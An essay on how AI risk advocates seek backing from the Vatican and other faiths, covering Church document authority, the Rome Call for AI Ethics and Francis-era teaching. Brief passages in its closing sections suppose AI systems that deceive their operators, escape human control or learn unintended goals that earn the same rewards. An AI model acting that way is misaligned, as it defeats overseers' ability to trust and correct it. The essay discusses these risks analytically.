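# Religious Authority and AI Risk: The Vatican, Other Faiths and the Search for Moral Legitimacy

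## Why AI risk advocates turn to religious authorities

AI risk advocates are the researchers, campaigners and organisations working to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Their gravest concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Discussion centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across the whole range of cognitive tasks (definitions vary), and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all of them. The advocates include well-known computer scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and campaigners such as the physicist Max Tegmark. Many others came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good and whose members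 mostly have no religion.

By the middle of the 2020s, some AI risk advocates were asking the pope for help. Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* was published while Catholics were awaiting the encyclical that became *Magnifica Humanitas*. (An encyclical is a papal teaching letter, among the most authoritative documents a pope issues.) The article says advocates hoped the Vatican would give them a rallying cry because the US government and the companies had "all but relinquished moral authority on AI". But observers expected the pope to write about child safety, lost jobs and damaged human relationships, and a group of activists was petitioning him to take AGI more seriously.

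Some politicians also look to the Church. JD Vance, the US vice president and a Catholic, said in a May 2025 interview that the American government "is not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes AI will bring, and that he thought the Church was. Vance has also argued repeatedly against heavy regulation of AI. His remark therefore helps the advocates less than it might seem to, since a government can leave moral questions about AI to the Church and still let companies set the rules.

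### What a church can supply

In *Managing Legitimacy*, the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995) distinguished three forms of legitimacy, which is roughly the general perception that an organisation is proper or desirable. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people support it because it benefits them, and moral legitimacy when they support it because they judge it right, whether or not they gain. It has cognitive legitimacy when it is so easy to understand and so taken for granted that nobody asks for a justification. Suchman was writing about organisations, but the distinction also applies fairly well to causes.

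AI risk is weak on the first count, since caution requires sacrifices now and the disaster it would prevent may never come. It is also weak on the third, because extinction by software takes a lot of explaining and still sounds like science fiction to many people. That leaves moral legitimacy, where advocates have arguments but little standing. Expertise in machine learning is a reason to listen to someone about what a system might do, but it gives them no special right to say what a society ought to permit, which is where a pope's authority lies.

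The case for acting on AI risk needs a moral premise, that nobody may gamble with the survival of humanity for profit or national advantage, and an empirical one, that AI systems of the kind now under development could cause human extinction. A religious leader can strengthen the moral premise but depends on the same experts as everyone else for the empirical one. People who reject the experts' forecast have no reason to change their minds just because a pope repeats it.

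The two sides also reach the moral premise through different reasoning. Catholic teaching on public questions begins from human dignity, the equal worth that every person has regardless of ability or usefulness. Much existential-risk work leans towards consequentialism, the view that only the value of an act's outcomes makes it right or wrong. A bishop and a risk researcher may therefore agree on a policy while rejecting each other's reasons for it.

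The Future of Life Institute, a secular group, gives its rationale in *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, which says that about 84% of the world's people subscribe to a traditional religion and objects that a few companies are making momentous decisions "on the basis of extremely unrepresentative beliefs". This argument is more about representation than moral truth. It does not require any religion to be right, only that the people making decisions for everyone should be a little more representative. It is also awkward for the institute's allies, because many of them are as secular as the engineers they criticise.

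The Catholic Church offers the largest audience of any religious body under a single leader. Vatican News (2025) reported 1.406 billion Catholics in 2023, up 1.15% in a year, with a fifth of them in Africa. Comboni Missionaries' *Catholics growing in Africa* reproduces later yearbook figures that put Catholics at about 17.8% of the world's population. These figures count baptised people, including many who never attend Mass and many who would not take a pope's advice on technology policy, so they measure reach better than support.

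The Church also has diplomats. The Holy See, its central government, is a subject of international law and deals with states in that capacity. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026), 184 states maintain diplomatic relations with it, as do the European Union and the Sovereign Military Order of Malta, and 93 of the embassies accredited to it are based in Rome. Advocates who want an international agreement on AI have an obvious use for this network, and no campaign group has anything comparable. Governments also have access to the Vatican, and a US State Department official told Transformer that the department was "actively talking to the Vatican" before the encyclical appeared.

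Distance from the industry's money is harder to document. The Church does not make its money from selling AI models, so a papal warning avoids the suspicion directed at an executive who warns about his own product, or at a campaigner whose grants come from technology fortunes. The Church does have contact with the industry, however. In November 2025, executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined politicians and safety activists at the Apostolic Palace to hear Leo XIV speak about children and AI.

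Advocates also have a historical precedent for turning to the Catholic Church. In 1891 Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on industrial labour. Historians usually date Catholic social teaching, the church's doctrine on work, property, peace and politics, from its publication. Transformer credits the encyclical with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. Robert Prevost chose the name Leo XIV partly in that pope's honour, according to Brookings' *Pope Leo’s moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026). The commentary calls his platform "unlike any other leader" but says its effect on governments and businesses is unclear.

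### How the Holy See speaks

News reports often say that "the Vatican" has called for something, but the phrase can refer to the pope, a department, a diplomat or a group of visiting scientists. How much weight the call deserves depends heavily on who made it.

The pope governs through the Roman Curia. Its present structure comes from *Praedicate Evangelium* (Francis, 2022), which gave it a Secretariat of State, sixteen departments called dicasteries, and various courts and financial offices. These bodies act in the pope's name, but a dicastery cannot make general law without his specific approval, and its head must inform him before it does anything "grave and extraordinary". Any document that concerns faith and morals goes first to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, whose doctrinal section is also responsible for answering questions raised by scientific advances. Any statement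 on international affairs needs clearance from the Secretariat of State, so a dicastery would need that clearance before calling publicly for a treaty on superintelligence.

The diplomats work in the Secretariat's section for relations with states, which deals with governments and represents the Holy See in intergovernmental organisations and conferences. Their statements at such conferences are the Holy See's policy, but being made there does not in itself make them teachings that Catholics must accept.

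The pontifical academies are bodies of scholars that study and advise. Francis lists them among institutions associated with the Holy See but outside the Curia "in the strict sense", each with its own legal personality. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences has 80 members, whom the pope appoints for life and who need not be Catholic, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Pontificia Academia Scientiarvm*. The Pontifical Academy for Life is under closer doctrinal control. Its statutes (Holy See, 2016) provide for an ecclesiastical counsellor who must ensure that its statements conform with Catholic doctrine, a post that stays vacant when a cleric is president or chancellor. An academy is the natural way in for a scientist with no standing in the Church, since it exists to talk to scientists, but its statements are not binding on anyone.

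Four kinds of document recur in the AI debate. In descending order of authority they are:

| Document | Who speaks | Weight for Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclical | The pope, to the bishops and through them to all the faithful | Part of the pope's ordinary teaching authority |
| Doctrinal note | A dicastery | Shares in the pope's ordinary teaching if it comes from the doctrine office with his express approval |
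| Papal message or address | The pope, to a particular audience or for an occasion | Lower as a form, though any established teaching it repeats keeps its own weight |
| Academy statement | The scholars who adopt or sign it | Scholarly authority only |

The ranking of Church documents by authority is clearer at the top and bottom than in the middle. Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* treats encyclicals as authoritative sources of Catholic teaching but notes that papal documents overlap, which makes them hard to sort. InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) places apostolic constitutions, which are mostly legislative, just above encyclicals and places messages well below. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN uses a slightly different order but also places addresses near the bottom. These guides rank the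 pope's own documents, and none of them settles how a dicastery's note compares with a papal speech. The note usually ranks higher because its authors drafted it as doctrine and other offices reviewed it.

How a Catholic should respond to a Church teaching depends on more than the document's rank. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction from the Congregation (now Dicastery) for the Doctrine of the Faith, distinguishes three degrees of assent. Teaching that the Church infallibly declares to be revealed by God calls for faith. Catholics must firmly accept and hold teaching that it proposes definitively because of a close connection with revelation. Teaching that it offers without meaning to be definitive calls for "religious submission of will and intellect", which requires more than polite silence but less than certainty. An encyclical on a social question ordinarily belongs to this last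 class. The instruction tells theologians to judge the weight of a particular passage by the nature of the document, how insistently the teaching recurs and how the text expresses it. A point that a pope repeats year after year may therefore carry more weight than one he makes in a single speech.

*Donum Veritatis* also says that Church authorities sometimes intervene in questions that mix solid principles with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that their documents on such practical judgments "might not be free from all deficiencies". It warns against concluding that the authorities are habitually mistaken. Still, the caveat about deficiencies bears directly on forecasts about AI. A Catholic has much more room to doubt that superintelligence is possible than to deny that all people have equal worth, even if the same encyclical affirmed both.

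A dispute over genetically modified crops shows what happens when people ignore these distinctions. In May 2009 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences hosted a closed study week on the subject. The National Catholic Reporter observed that supporters and opponents of the crops were both clamouring for Vatican backing because they thought it could frame the moral debate. The forty participants, seven of them academicians, signed a statement urging governments to free the technology from "excessive, unscientific regulation". When a publisher released it in 2010, some news agencies reported a Vatican endorsement. Federico Lombardi, the Vatican's spokesman, corrected them in a declaration carried by the Vatican Information Service (2010). He said that the statement had the academic authority of its signatories, but that it was not the academy's, because the other members had not been consulted, and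 was not an official position of the Holy See.

Catholic News Service reported that most participants in the Vatican meeting had long supported the crops, and that some had invented them or worked for companies selling the seeds. At least four speakers had ties to the agribusiness company Monsanto.

Statements about AI require the same care. In October 2025 Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the pope on AI, signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. An adviser's signature does not give a statement any rank among church documents. A month earlier, a workshop in the Vatican had produced a "Global appeal" asking for a similar prohibition. It was addressed to Leo XIV, but that does not mean he supported it.

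### What the advocates ask for

In the cases from 2020 to 2026, AI risk advocates asked religious leaders for three kinds of help: endorsing their concern, convening the parties, and mobilising believers. A single event may involve more than one of these requests.

An endorsement is a public statement that the danger is real and that people should act on it. Tegmark asked for one at the Vatican in October 2024, when, by the Future of Life Institute's account, he urged the Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that help humanity and the pursuit of a "digital god" that might escape human control. This is the riskiest request for the Church to grant, because the pope would be publicly supporting a disputed forecast, and its failure would embarrass the Church. He can also grant part of the request by condemning AI's effects on children or workers without mentioning extinction, and then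 both the advocates and their critics can quote him.

Hosting a meeting commits a church to less than an endorsement does, because the church need not take a position on the subject. It can still offer neutral ground, an invitation that few people refuse, and perhaps an audience with the pope. Benanti assembled the working group for the September 2025 workshop, and Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Tegmark all joined it. But outsiders readily mistake the guests' views for the host's, as they did with the crop scientists. The choice of guests therefore matters more than the host's neutrality suggests, and an advocate who cannot get an endorsement has some reason to settle for a meeting.

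Mobilising believers means getting clergy and congregations to teach, petition or vote, and Rome's role in this is limited. Francis left local bishops to handle questions they know at first hand, provided these do not affect the unity of the Church, and other Christian bodies and other faiths do not answer to the pope. The Future of Life Institute has therefore also turned to regional leaders. In November 2024 it helped to organise a meeting in Abuja at which Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that they should take a lead on AI through education and governance. In July 2025 it supported a consultation in Nairobi for twenty-five African bishops and archbishops of several denominations. Whether these meetings influence congregations depends on what the clergy do afterwards.

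## The Rome Call for AI Ethics

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary pledge to develop and use artificial intelligence according to six broad principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life launched it on 28 February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign. By then church officials and technology executives had been meeting in private for about four years.

### From private talks to a public pledge

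In 2016 some Silicon Valley executives at a conference in the Bay Area asked a French priest, Éric Salobir, how to contact the Vatican. They included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI. The Minerva Dialogues, annual closed-door meetings between technologists and church officials, grew out of that conversation, according to The Irish Times' *The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican’s Work*. The first took place in a Dominican library in Rome, next to the church of Santa Maria sopra Minerva. Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop and Vatican official who attended, recalls that the executives "wanted to alert us to something that was coming". They were interested in religious traditions generally, but the Catholic Church had a headquarters they could approach.

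Later guests included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Hoffman, who calls himself a "mystical atheist", recruited other AI executives. Part of his pitch, according to an article saved on Readwise, is that the Catholics do not proselytise and often just ask questions. Tighe remembers thinking, during a session on AI in diagnosis and personalised treatment, that such tools would widen the gap between patients unless health systems became fairer first. When the participants met Pope Francis in March 2023, he asked whether national and international institutions could hold technology companies accountable (Francis, 2023, *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*).

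Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, said in Crux's *Silicon Valley priest says Big Tech is open to Vatican on AI* (2026) that executives from across the industry had come to the Vatican for conversations "all behind the scenes". Because these talks are private, outsiders cannot judge whether they changed what any company did. The Rome Call was at least a public text that companies signed.

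The Call belongs to the Academy for Life, whereas the Dicastery for Culture and Education organised the 2023 Dialogues. In February 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met Pope Francis at the Vatican to discuss AI ethics, and the Academy announced that it and Microsoft would sponsor a prize for a doctoral dissertation on AI "at the service of human life", as Dobush (2019) reported in *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope*. Before the launch, the Academy's media manager, Fabrizio Mastrofini, said that the companies had contacted the Academy, according to Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020).

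The papal adviser Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan, helped to develop the pledge. Helen McClenahan reports for OSV News that he and Smith met at the Vatican while working on it. Benanti teaches at the Gregorian University in Rome and became scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation. The foundation, a non-profit that Francis established in April 2021, promotes the Call from the Academy's offices. Its *Mission Report* (2024) describes Benanti as one of the Call's main proponents. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general appointed him to an advisory body on AI.

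Accounts differ on how much Microsoft and IBM contributed to the text. The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) credits the Academy with the drafting and describes the two companies' signatures as a show of support. A Religion News Service report, published by Christian Today as *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), says the Academy and the Italian government drafted the text in collaboration with technology companies, including Microsoft and IBM.

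The signing closed a conference on "the 'good' algorithm". The first signatories were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Paglia read out a speech prepared by Francis, who did not sign the Call himself. Francis (2023) gave his support later, at a meeting in January 2023. In *To Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, he praised the signatories' commitment and said that the Call could be "a useful tool for a common dialogue", but he did not make it Catholic teaching.

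### What the text requires

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and covers three areas: ethics, education and rights. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and does not cite scripture, so people of any religion or none can sign it.

Under the Rome Call's ethics section, AI must serve every human being, discriminate against nobody and protect the environment. People must also know when they are dealing with a machine, so a bank that puts a chatbot on its helpline would have to tell its customers. The education section mostly concerns governments and schools, since it covers new curricula and lifelong learning. But it also calls for offline services for the elderly, so a company that moved its services online would have to keep another way for older customers to reach it.

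The part on rights comes closest to law. The signatories agree only that it will be essential "to consider some form of" a "duty of explanation". Under such a duty, a lender whose software refused a loan would have to tell the applicant how the software reached its decision and what its purpose was. This part also encourages new regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

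The Call then sets out its six principles under the name "algor-ethics", which means building ethics into an algorithm from the start of its design. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications. Transparency would require the company to be able to tell rejected applicants what counted against them. Inclusion would require the software to work as well for people with disabilities or unusual careers as for everyone else. Under the principle of responsibility, neither the company nor the employer could blame the algorithm for a wrongful rejection. Impartiality would require the company to test whether the software favoured, for example, men or one ethnic group, and to correct it if so. Reliability would mean that similar applications received similar scores, and security and privacy would require the company to protect the applicants' data.

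The Call itself contains no such examples. Its whole entry on reliability is "AI systems must be able to work reliably", which is so vague that a company is unlikely to conclude it is in breach. The entry on transparency requires only that systems be explainable "in principle". This qualification suits companies selling large language models, whose workings researchers can still explain only in part.

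The RenAIssance Foundation has since strengthened the wording. In the original, the sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles. The foundation now states on its web page *The call* that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" them, and that AI systems must be "understandable to all".

The Call has no means of enforcing its principles. Its text does not oblige signatories to report on their conduct or submit to an audit, and it sets no penalty for breaking the pledge. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page goes a little further, requiring organisations that join to make concrete commitments, report the initiatives they undertake and have no policies incompatible with the principles. But it gives no deadline or format for the reports, and it does not specify who checks them or what happens to an organisation that fails to deliver.

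The other large omission is catastrophic risk. The text warns about machines gradually replacing people and mentions technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human", but it does not discuss humans losing control of AI, extinction or autonomous weapons. This is not surprising, because in early 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT, most discussion of AI ethics was about bias and privacy. Still, the principles apply to how a system treats the people it affects, and none of them limits how powerful it may become. Microsoft later invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, whose stated aim is to build AGI, and nothing in the pledge prohibited this. The superintelligence statement that Benanti signed in 2025 asks for much more than the Call does.

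### Who signed later

The Academy first extended the pledge to universities. Eight signed in October 2022 at the University of Notre Dame, Indiana, during a summit the Academy organised with the university and IBM. The Academy then turned to other religions. On 10 January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, representing the president of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, signed at the Vatican alongside Paglia. Francis told the gathering that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm, a more definite statement than any in the document they were signing.

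The largest gathering took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists eleven religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), from one of the organisers, includes Buddhism, Shinto, Confucianism, Hinduism, Sikhism and Bahá'í among the Asian traditions represented. Andrea Ciucci, the priest who helped coordinate the event, told Religion News Service that if the religions sat down to discuss theology, "we will never get out of it alive", but that they could all sit at a table to do something for humanity.

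The Holy See Press Office called the Rome Call platform "representative of most people on the planet", on the grounds that 85% of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and leaders representing all the major religions had signed. This does not follow, because the leaders had not consulted their believers and most religions have no single leader who could sign for them. The Future of Life Institute uses almost the same statistic to argue that AI companies are unrepresentative, and its argument has the same problem if the remedy is a meeting of clergy.

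The Hiroshima meeting produced some more specific demands. Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies the six principles to generative AI. It requires that users be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and calls for standards for certifying where digital content came from. A developer could meet or fail these demands, which is hard to say of the 2020 text. The group's separate *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024) calls for the abolition of nuclear weapons and asks the world not to use AI to harm or destroy life. Yet even in a city that an atomic bomb had destroyed, participants preferred to talk about AI's contribution to peace than about any apocalyptic threat from it, according to Christian Today.

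Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed the Rome Call in April 2024, and Qualcomm and Salesforce followed in June and October 2025. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as earlier technology signatories but does not mention OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Apart from Microsoft, the prominent corporate signatories mostly sell chips, networking equipment and business software, and are not the developers that AI risk advocates worry about most.

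The Call was still active in 2026, though its newer signatories were smaller organisations. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Civil society* page shows that the Ursuline Academy, a girls' school in Dallas, joined in November 2025 and a Shia Muslim association in January 2026. In March the foundation presented an agreement with the UN's University for Peace. In May, ten days after the date of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, Paglia's successor, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today" (RenAIssance Foundation, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026). But by then the Vatican had issued its own, more authoritative documents, including the 2025 doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*.

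### The charge of ethics washing

Critics almost immediately accused the Call of ethics washing, the use of ethical promises to deflect criticism and ward off regulation. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) objected that the principles were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's, and that the Call encouraged regulation without proposing any mechanism for it. In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that companies needed binding, detailed policies to hold them accountable. Her institute wanted them to open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers, and the Call requires neither. In 2026 critics revived the complaint, accusing the AI companies then visiting Rome of "Vatican-washing".

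The foundation offers signatories membership of a network and a listing on its website. Robbins also met Francis privately on the day he signed, according to ABC News' *Cisco Systems joins Microsoft, IBM in Vatican pledge*. Signing may help firms commercially too, by giving them a pledge made at the Vatican to show clients. Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, told Religion News Service that technology firms' clients increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy.

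It is much harder to find anything that a signatory gives up. IBM has pointed out that the six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency. In a statement carried by TelecomDrive's *Qualcomm signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, Qualcomm's chief executive said that the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles". A company that repeats its existing commitments takes on no new obligation, though the companies may have meant these statements as evidence of sincerity.

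This overlap also makes it hard to trace any conduct to the pledge. Microsoft, for instance, said that it had cut off significant sales on the advice of its own AI ethics committee, and a similar decision after February 2020 might have had nothing to do with the Call. Stronger evidence would be a company changing or withdrawing a product soon after signing, for reasons it connected with the Call, while comparable companies that had not signed made no such change. The foundation's *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023 describes conferences, signings, a research paper on AI and migration, and three videos that Smith promoted on social media, but no change in any company's products or policies. It also doesn't reproduce the reports that signatories agree to make.

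The Academy never presented the pledge as sufficient. Paglia called the first signing "not a culmination, but a starting point", in the launch statement preserved in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022). He hoped it would become a movement with a common ethical language, and said that joining would have costs for the companies, without giving a figure. Pegoraro made a similar case when Salesforce signed, arguing that large companies have the expertise to turn abstract principles into practice. Their case has some merit, because people who disagree about much else need a shared vocabulary before they can negotiate rules, and the Call brought together Israeli rabbis, Emirati sheikhs and American executives. Its text also states that legal regulation is indispensable "in some cases", which suggests that keeping regulators away was not its only purpose.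 The Next Web argued, however, that companies that see regulation coming have good reason to welcome it in general terms and then try to shape the details.

Nobody has shown that the companies signed in bad faith to avoid regulation. The lesser charge, that their reputations benefited from promises nobody can check, is well supported. Paglia's defence that the Call was a starting point has also weakened, because after six years it has many more signatories but still no published system for holding them to it.

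The pope has since identified the same gap in AI governance generally. On 30 October 2026, Leo XIV (2026) told a meeting organised by the Academy for Life that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that institutions able to put them into practice are missing (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability, which is close to what Whittaker wanted on the day of the launch. The Academy could make a modest start by publishing the reports its signatories have already agreed to write.

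## Vatican teaching on AI under Pope Francis

Between December 2023 and January 2025 the Vatican set out its position on AI in a papal message, a speech to the leaders of the G7 and a long doctrinal note. When AI risk advocates approached Rome at about this time, the Church already wanted binding international law on AI and a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets. It was much less interested in AGI. Leo XIV inherited this position when he became pope in May 2025.

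### The call for a treaty

Every year the pope publishes a message for the World Day of Peace, which Catholics mark on 1 January. In the message for 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Francis (2023) urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. The Rome Call had relied on companies' promises, but Francis now wrote that it was not enough to presume that the designers of algorithms would act ethically. He wanted bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people AI affects.

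The treaty Francis proposed would cover AI "in its many forms", and his message discusses systems ranging from chatbots that invent facts to software that assesses mortgage applicants and asylum seekers. He thought international organisations could help to enforce the treaty, but he did not specify what it should prohibit. Governments could therefore conclude such a treaty without mentioning superintelligence, although advocates of an agreement on superintelligence can fairly cite his support for negotiating.

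Two passages in the message are less about existential risk than they sound. Francis wrote that technical advances were giving people options, some of which "may pose a risk to our survival", but he was writing about science and technology in general, with a footnote to *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. His warning about loss of control was that people would lose control over themselves through an obsessive wish to overcome every limit by technical means. He blamed this on the "technocratic paradigm", his term for a mentality that expects technology to solve every problem and puts efficiency first.

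### The speech to the G7

On 14 June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, according to *Pope to G7* (White, 2024). He read out only part of his text because speakers had a time limit, but the full text went into the official record (Sunday Examiner, *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*).

The Holy See Press Office published the full text of Francis's G7 address as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Francis described AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people use it, but he called it a tool *sui generis*, or of its own kind, because it can adapt to its task and, if its designers allow, make choices independently of the user. A knife, by contrast, is entirely under the control of the person holding it.

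He then distinguished a machine's choice, which selects an option by fixed criteria or statistical inference, from a human decision, which also takes practical wisdom and an evaluation of what is at stake. His example was software that helps judges determine whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts reoffending from data that may include ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and even an unpaid parking fine from years ago can affect the result. It cannot take into account that people change and can surprise everyone. A judge who simply follows the prediction lets a machine determine a person's future.

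Francis applied the distinction to war. The peace message had asked for human oversight of autonomous weapons, and he now asked governments to ban their use, because "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being".

Immediately afterwards he said that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced AI was used well, and that programs would probably soon communicate with each other to improve their own performance. This is closer to AI risk advocates' worries than anything in the peace message, but he drew no catastrophic conclusion from it, saying only that complex tools would shape people's lives even more than simple ones had. Later in the speech he described generative AI as rearranging existing content without developing new analyses or concepts. That has turned out to be wrong, as AI systems have since produced original research. A listener who believed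 his description in 2024 would have had little reason to worry about AGI.

### What *Antiqua et Nova* means by intelligence

*Antiqua et Nova* is much longer than either papal text and, as a doctrinal note, ranks above a speech. The Vatican's doctrine office and its Dicastery for Culture and Education issued it on 28 January 2025, after Francis approved it and ordered its publication. One of its four signatories was Paul Tighe, the bishop who had met Silicon Valley executives at the Minerva Dialogues.

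Filipović describes the Vatican's note *Antiqua et nova* as a summary of its various earlier statements on AI. *AI and the Vatican* observes that the doctrine office has often published notes to correct errors, but did not write this one for that purpose. News coverage concentrated on the note's call for regulation, but Commonweal pointed out that much of the text is a reflection on what a human being is.

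The two dicasteries begin by questioning an assumption they find in most talk about AI, that "intelligence" means the same thing in a machine as in a person. Engineers use the word functionally. Under the Turing test, for example, a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's, however it produces that behaviour. The dicasteries argue that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. They take from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas a distinction between *ratio*, which reasons step by step towards a judgment, and *intellectus*, which grasps a truth directly. Reasoning depends on this direct grasp, since an argument has to start from something the reasoner already sees to be true.

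Human intelligence is also embodied. On this view, body and soul form a single nature, and the soul does not normally know anything without the body. People learn through their senses and emotions, and from experiences such as illness or reconciliation, over a life that is unique to each of them. Their intelligence is also relational, because they learn with and through others. The dicasteries give the example of a friend who knows the right word to say. Finally, human intelligence is directed to truth. People want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer has no practical use and cannot be measured, and for believers this search ends in God.

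According to the Vatican, an AI system has no body, its training on data is nothing like a child's growth, and its logical and mathematical framework inherently limits it. The dicasteries conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. They insist on this distinction for a moral reason. If people equate intelligence with the ability to perform tasks, they may start to value one another by performance too, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient would then seem to be worth less.

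The argument is more useful for understanding human beings than for predicting what machines might do. Even if it is entirely right and no AI system will ever understand anything, a system that only produced the outputs of intelligence could still design a pathogen or deceive its operators. These are tasks, and the dicasteries accept that AI can already surpass people at tasks in many fields. Risk researchers generally use "intelligence" only in the functional sense, so the note doesn't contradict them, although a reader who remembers only that AI is "but a pale reflection of humanity" may well think it does.

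Some parts of the argument are easier to challenge than others. A chatbot has no body, but engineers can put a model into a robot, and the dicasteries would then have to show, as they probably could, that sensors and motors do not amount to a lived body. They also write that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves more room for future AI to do so than their claims about inherent limits do.

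### AGI and responsibility

*Antiqua et Nova* mentions AGI in only three places. Near the beginning, the Vatican defines AGI much as researchers do and notes that some people expect it to reach superintelligence. It adds that others fear such developments could one day "eclipse the human person", and that some would welcome this. A footnote connects these positions with transhumanists, who want technology to overcome biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect technology to alter people so much that they are no longer truly human. The Vatican criticises both groups for treating the body as an obstacle.

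In another footnote, the dicasteries apply their argument about intelligence to AGI, writing that even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". AGI is last mentioned in a section on humanity's relationship with God, where the dicasteries call AGI hypothetical and describe some scientists' and futurists' optimism about it. They warn that people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning, which would be idolatry. They add that because people made the idol, they would be worshipping themselves and would become enslaved to their own work.

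*Antiqua et Nova* treats AGI mainly as a mistaken idea about human beings and a possible idol, and hardly at all as a safety problem. Three months earlier, Tegmark had warned the Vatican about a "digital god" that might escape human control. The idol described in *Antiqua et Nova* would be dangerous even if humans kept full control of it.

The dicasteries argue that only a human being can be a moral agent, because only a human being acts freely and can follow a conscience. People must therefore bear the responsibility when an AI system causes harm, but deep neural networks make it hard to work out which people, since nobody may be able to reconstruct how the system reached its result. The dicasteries want accountability at every stage, including from users, who remain responsible for whatever power they delegate. A hospital could use AI to help with a diagnosis, for instance, but a person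 would have to decide on the treatment.

Paragraph 45 comes closest to the advocates' concerns. The Vatican acknowledges there that as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish", and it asks how to ensure that AI systems work for people's good and not against them. Researchers call much the same question the alignment problem. But the Vatican also states that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which many alignment researchers doubt. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, so a system may learn to pursue an unintended goal that earns the same rewards.

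### Where the note uses the phrase "existential risk"

*Antiqua et Nova* uses the phrase "existential risk" once, in paragraph 101, in its section on war. The preceding paragraphs argue that remote-controlled weapons have made their users less aware of the devastation they cause. Autonomous weapons, it says, make war easier to wage, which conflicts with the principle that war must be a last resort, and they could start an arms race. Because these weapons also lack the human capacity for moral judgment, the document repeats Francis's call to ban their use.

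The Vatican argues that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It says this is why some AI researchers worry that such technology poses an existential risk, since it could act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity. The Vatican writes that this danger "demands serious attention" and relates it to the Church's long-standing concern about weapons with uncontrollable destructive power.

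In context, the phrase applies to autonomous weapons. The dicasteries attribute the fear to researchers and take it seriously, but they do not estimate how likely the disaster is. In the next paragraph they give it lower priority, calling the misuse of AI by malicious people "more immediate and pressing" than AI's theoretical risks.

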